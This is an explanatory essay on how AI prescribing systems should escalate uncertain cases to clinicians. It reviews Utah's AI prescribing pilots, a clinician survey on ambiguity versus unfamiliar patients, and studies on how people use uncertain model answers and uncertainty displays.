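When a system abstains and passes a case to a person (escalation), the designer has to choose whether to show the person the system's tentative answer, several possible answers, or no answer. The best choice may depend on why the system is unsure. If it is unsure which of two well-studied drugs is better, a doctor can compare them herself, but if it was trained on very little data about the kind of patient she is treating, she may be better off without its guess.

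Utah allows AI systems to prescribe drugs. In one pilot, which began in January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and transfers patients to a doctor if they need more attention. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automatic refills soon.

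A newer pilot covers first prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A system from Nolla Health can prescribe creams and other topical treatments for non-severe acne, choosing only from preapproved options. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. Later, a physician will check a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027. A third company, August AI, had permission to renew prescriptions but had not started by early October.

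Nolla's stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on how uncertain its recommendation is for a particular patient. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. At that rate, they would disagree with fewer than 20 of every 500 recommendations, but the average doesn't identify which ones.

### Two reasons for low confidence

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights about what they would want from such systems. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. The survey asked them to imagine that an AI agent had escalated a new prescription to them because its confidence was low. In one version, the agent was unsure because several drugs were clinically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, it was unsure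 because its training data contained few similar patients. The first describes aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, though the survey did not use these terms.

Most of the clinicians (59.8%) said the two situations required fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, while 9.8% saw minor differences, 22.7% would review both in the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. The clinicians then chose what the screen should show in each situation.

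| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs, each with a confidence value | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Something else, or unsure | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The shift between the columns is large and statistically significant, which is good evidence that many clinicians think it matters why a system is uncertain, even without training in uncertainty theory. But fewer than half chose to see clinical data alone for the unfamiliar patient, and some wrote that they wanted both the data and the competing options.

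These are stated preferences. Nobody in the survey reviewed an actual case or wrote a prescription, so the answers don't show which display leads to better prescribing. Most respondents also came from a single university hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues suspect that people with negative views of AI prescribing were more likely to respond.

### Escalation and liability

Few of the clinicians supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. At most 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

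When asked how much an escalation mechanism would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without one. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians regard escalation as a precondition. That is a fair reading, but it does not follow that two thirds would accept AI prescribing with such a mechanism, because anyone who opposed AI prescribing in any form had no better answer to choose.

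Respondents also compared two agents with one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much less safe) to 5 (much safer). An agent with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 on average and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06. The low second score is surprising, because even a badly calibrated agent passes some cases to a doctor. The clinicians may have feared that doctors would relax if they expected the agent to flag difficult cases. They may also have taken "uncalibrated" to mean faulty, since the survey did not explain the word.

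Only 5.3% thought the AI company should set the confidence level that triggers escalation. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5%.

The liability questions described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. In two scenarios the agent neither reported its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. In each pair, the agent's confidence was high in one scenario and low in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

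On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest when the agent had escalated a low-confidence case and the clinician had agreed. However, the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents held least responsible in every scenario, so it doesn't show that they blamed the clinician less than the company.

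Two smaller differences involve the agent's confidence. Without escalation, respondents blamed the company 0.29 points more if the agent had been confident. With escalation, they blamed the clinician 0.16 points more if the agent had been unsure. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians will accept more responsibility when a system reports its uncertainty and leaves them a real decision. The scenarios can't isolate the effect of reporting uncertainty, because the agent's report, the escalation and the clinician's agreement always occurred together.

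LaRocco and colleagues also propose dividing liability by the source of the uncertainty. Responsibility would rest mainly with the clinician if several drugs were defensible and the clinician chose between them, and more with the developer if the system had been working outside its competence. The survey did not test this, since the liability scenarios gave no reason for the agent's low confidence.

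### Whether to withhold the recommendation

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the system should make no recommendation for an unfamiliar patient, because a doctor might defer to it even though no one has validated it on such cases. A warning beside the recommendation would work only if the doctor resisted automation bias, whereas withholding the recommendation leaves her nothing to defer to. In the ambiguous case, they favour a list of options, because there the model's comparison rests on real data.

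How strong this argument is depends on how much a wrong answer hurts and how often the answer is wrong. Let $r$ be the share of escalated cases in which the model's recommendation is right, $g$ the accuracy a doctor gains from seeing a right recommendation, and $l$ the accuracy she loses from seeing a wrong one. If all errors are equally serious, showing the recommendation helps on average when

$$r\,g>(1-r)\,l.$$

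Suppose the model is right for 40% of unfamiliar patients, and a correct recommendation raises the doctor's accuracy by 15 percentage points while a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. Showing her the recommendations then lowers her accuracy on these patients by 3 points overall. If a wrong recommendation lowers her accuracy by only 5 points, showing them raises her overall accuracy by 3 points.

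The training data also included patients like the survey's unfamiliar one, though they were rare. A model trained on few cases of a rare genetic disorder may still have learned that one of the candidate drugs is dangerous for people with failing kidneys, and withholding all of its output would hide that warning. If such patients are just as unfamiliar to the doctor, an empty screen does not help her choose a suitable drug. A display could keep the kidney warning and drop the ranking of drugs, or show a recommendation with the reason for doubting it, but the survey offered neither option.

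The rule also requires the system to detect when it lacks evidence, which is a serious obstacle because estimates of epistemic uncertainty are unreliable. Some evidential classifiers learn to report ambiguous cases as cases with no evidence. A system that made this mistake would withhold a useful comparison of well-studied drugs. Mistaking ignorance for ambiguity is probably worse, because the doctor would see a baseless list of options with confidence values and take it for a summary of the medical evidence.

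LaRocco and colleagues accept that real patients often combine both kinds of uncertainty and that the distinction may be unstable in practice. Critics could add that restricting what a system may prescribe, as Utah has done with acne creams, might be a simpler way for regulators to achieve safety. LaRocco and colleagues reply that when a system acts alone, each decision still needs some signal of uncertainty so that people can stop the system in time and examine its errors later. A short list of permitted drugs limits the harm from a wrong prescription but does not identify patients who should receive none of them.

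They also argue that a system with all these safeguards would hardly be autonomous and would resemble closely supervised decision support. That depends on how often the system escalates requests. A refill service that escalated one request in 50 would still decide the other 49 alone.

### What people did with uncertain answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides some behavioural evidence on showing people competing answers when a model is unsure. The researchers gave people questions that included reading comprehension, fact-finding, hard science problems and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The final comparison used 122 of the questions on which it was least confident. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

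One group answered without help. Another first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third saw the question broken into smaller parts and answered the parts the model was unsure about. The model then combined all the partial answers into a final one.

| Help given | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
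| The model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question broken into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. They report that when the first choice was wrong, 61.0% of responses adopted one of the model's suggestions. Of those, 22.0% were correct, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes right, compared with 28.9% of the responses that rejected the suggestions.

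The evidence that people relied on the model too much is weaker than this suggests. People did no worse with the two answers than without them, even where the model was wrong. Some asymmetry is also unavoidable, because the right answer was always on the screen in one set of questions and only sometimes in the other. The published margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

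In this experiment, $l$ in the inequality was not positive, so showing the model's answers helped overall. Accuracy across the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, even though the model answered only 38% of them correctly. This counts against a general rule of withholding uncertain answers.

This matters less when the person is an expert. Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, who correctly answered only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so a bad suggestion could not lower their accuracy on those questions by much. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where people did much better unaided, wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy but quotations from sources did not. A specialist has more correct judgements that a wrong recommendation could change, so withholding the recommendation may suit her better than it suits a layperson. The system could still show her relevant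 evidence.

Xu and colleagues selected questions by low confidence without separating ambiguity from ignorance. Some questions were about matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funnier, and others were about obscure facts. The experiment therefore can't show whether competing answers are more useful for one kind of question than the other. The researchers noticed that people sometimes settled on the first suggestion when the second was correct. A doctor might likewise settle on the first drug in a list, even if the list was meant to present the drugs as equally defensible.

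Breaking questions into parts changed accuracy only slightly in both sets, and the differences from unaided people were not significant. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of overreliance to people not seeing the model's answers, but the screen did show the model's answer to each part, though not a final answer. The method failed on the suspicious-behaviour questions for a different reason. The model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its sub-questions addressed whether the assistant was acting deceptively.

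On 306 of those questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5), so no confidence threshold would have sent the right cases to a person. In one set, the model was right only 59.4% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

Even perfect escalation would have had limited value in this study. On the full test set of 952 questions, the model was right on 68.9%, and people were right where it was wrong on only 8.9%. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had almost no chance of confirming it. Doctors reviewing prescriptions know far more about their subject than these participants did, so they may be able to correct a much larger share of errors.

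### Displays with more than one kind of uncertainty

A clinician can use the reason for a system's uncertainty only if she understands the display. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts, try software that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many nurses will be absent. One version showed each forecast as a single line. Another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, which widened on days when the forecast was less certain. The band combined aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

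Many of the staff misread the band. Asked which days were most uncertain, they often pointed to where it was highest instead of where it was widest. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, counting both wrong choices and missed days. The average was 0.31 for finding the most uncertain days in the absence forecast and 0.38 for finding the least uncertain days in the care forecast. A note explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty did not solve the problem.

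The staff remained good at the more practical task of finding days when the schedule needed changing, with average scores of 0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it. But their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, which Rollwagen and colleagues treat as a drawback of showing uncertainty. Lower confidence might have been appropriate, since forecasts of sick leave a month ahead are uncertain, but the staff had misread the band, so the information in it could hardly explain the drop. Confidence was 4.44 with a version that also showed how past forecasts had turned out, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

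Some who understood the band still saw no use for it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said they would plan for spare staff if absences were very uncertain. Nine participants wanted the software to explain its forecasts, and one wondered why it could predict absences precisely on some days and not on others. A combined band does not show why. If absences on a given day are erratic, the planner needs spare staff, but if the model has little data on public holidays, the planner may do better to consult last year's rota.

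Sixteen people are too few for precise estimates, but the misreadings were common enough to be a concern. The participants were professionals using a tool designed for their work, and most had long experience planning shifts.

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested displays that showed two kinds of uncertainty separately. In three experiments, over 900 members of the public played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. Each chart showed a wind forecast with a band for its statistical spread, and most also gave the forecaster's confidence in the forecast as a whole. The spread roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, while the forecaster's confidence reflects doubts about the evidence or the model, which are largely epistemic. However, the confidence came from an imagined human forecaster, not from a model's estimate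 of its own epistemic uncertainty.

Participants decided whether to shut off the power before the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. A correct choice earned 5 cents, each shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in a dangerous wind cost 10 cents. If $p$ is the probability of a dangerous wind, shutting off pays better when $5p-2>5(1-p)-10p$, which means $p>0.35$. The charts mostly showed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50% or 75%, so the best policy was to leave the power on at 5% and 25% and shut it off at 50% and 75%.

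Low forecaster confidence led people to make the wrong choice more often on both sides of this threshold. They shut off the power more often at 25% and less often at 50% and 75%. Caution could explain only the first change. A consistent decision-maker also wouldn't make both changes by adjusting the forecast towards a fixed expectation. Her expectation would have to be above 35% for her to shut off the power at 25%, but then her estimate at 75% would also stay above 35%, and she would still shut it off. Fygenson and colleagues think that low confidence made people less sure what action the forecast called for, which fits the pattern better.

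Responding to the confidence label cost people money on average because the researchers set the outcomes to match the probabilities in the charts, but it was not clearly a mistake. In real life, low confidence might mean that the stated 25% was wrong. Fygenson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much such a label should change the decision. A prescriber would face the same problem if a system gave a drug a 75% chance of working and added that it had data on few similar patients. She would know to trust the figure less, but not whether to raise or lower it.

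The confidence label usually had broadly similar effects whether it was a line of text, a coloured icon, a blurred icon or a change to the colour or transparency of the band. The exceptions were transparent icons and a dark fog around the band, which made people react more strongly to low confidence below the threshold and less strongly above it. "Medium" confidence was not consistently different from "high", so a third level may add clutter without helping. Participants associated red, yellow and green with danger more than they did other designs, so a doctor who saw a drug marked in red might conclude that it was harmful, when the colour only meant that the system had little data on patients like hers.
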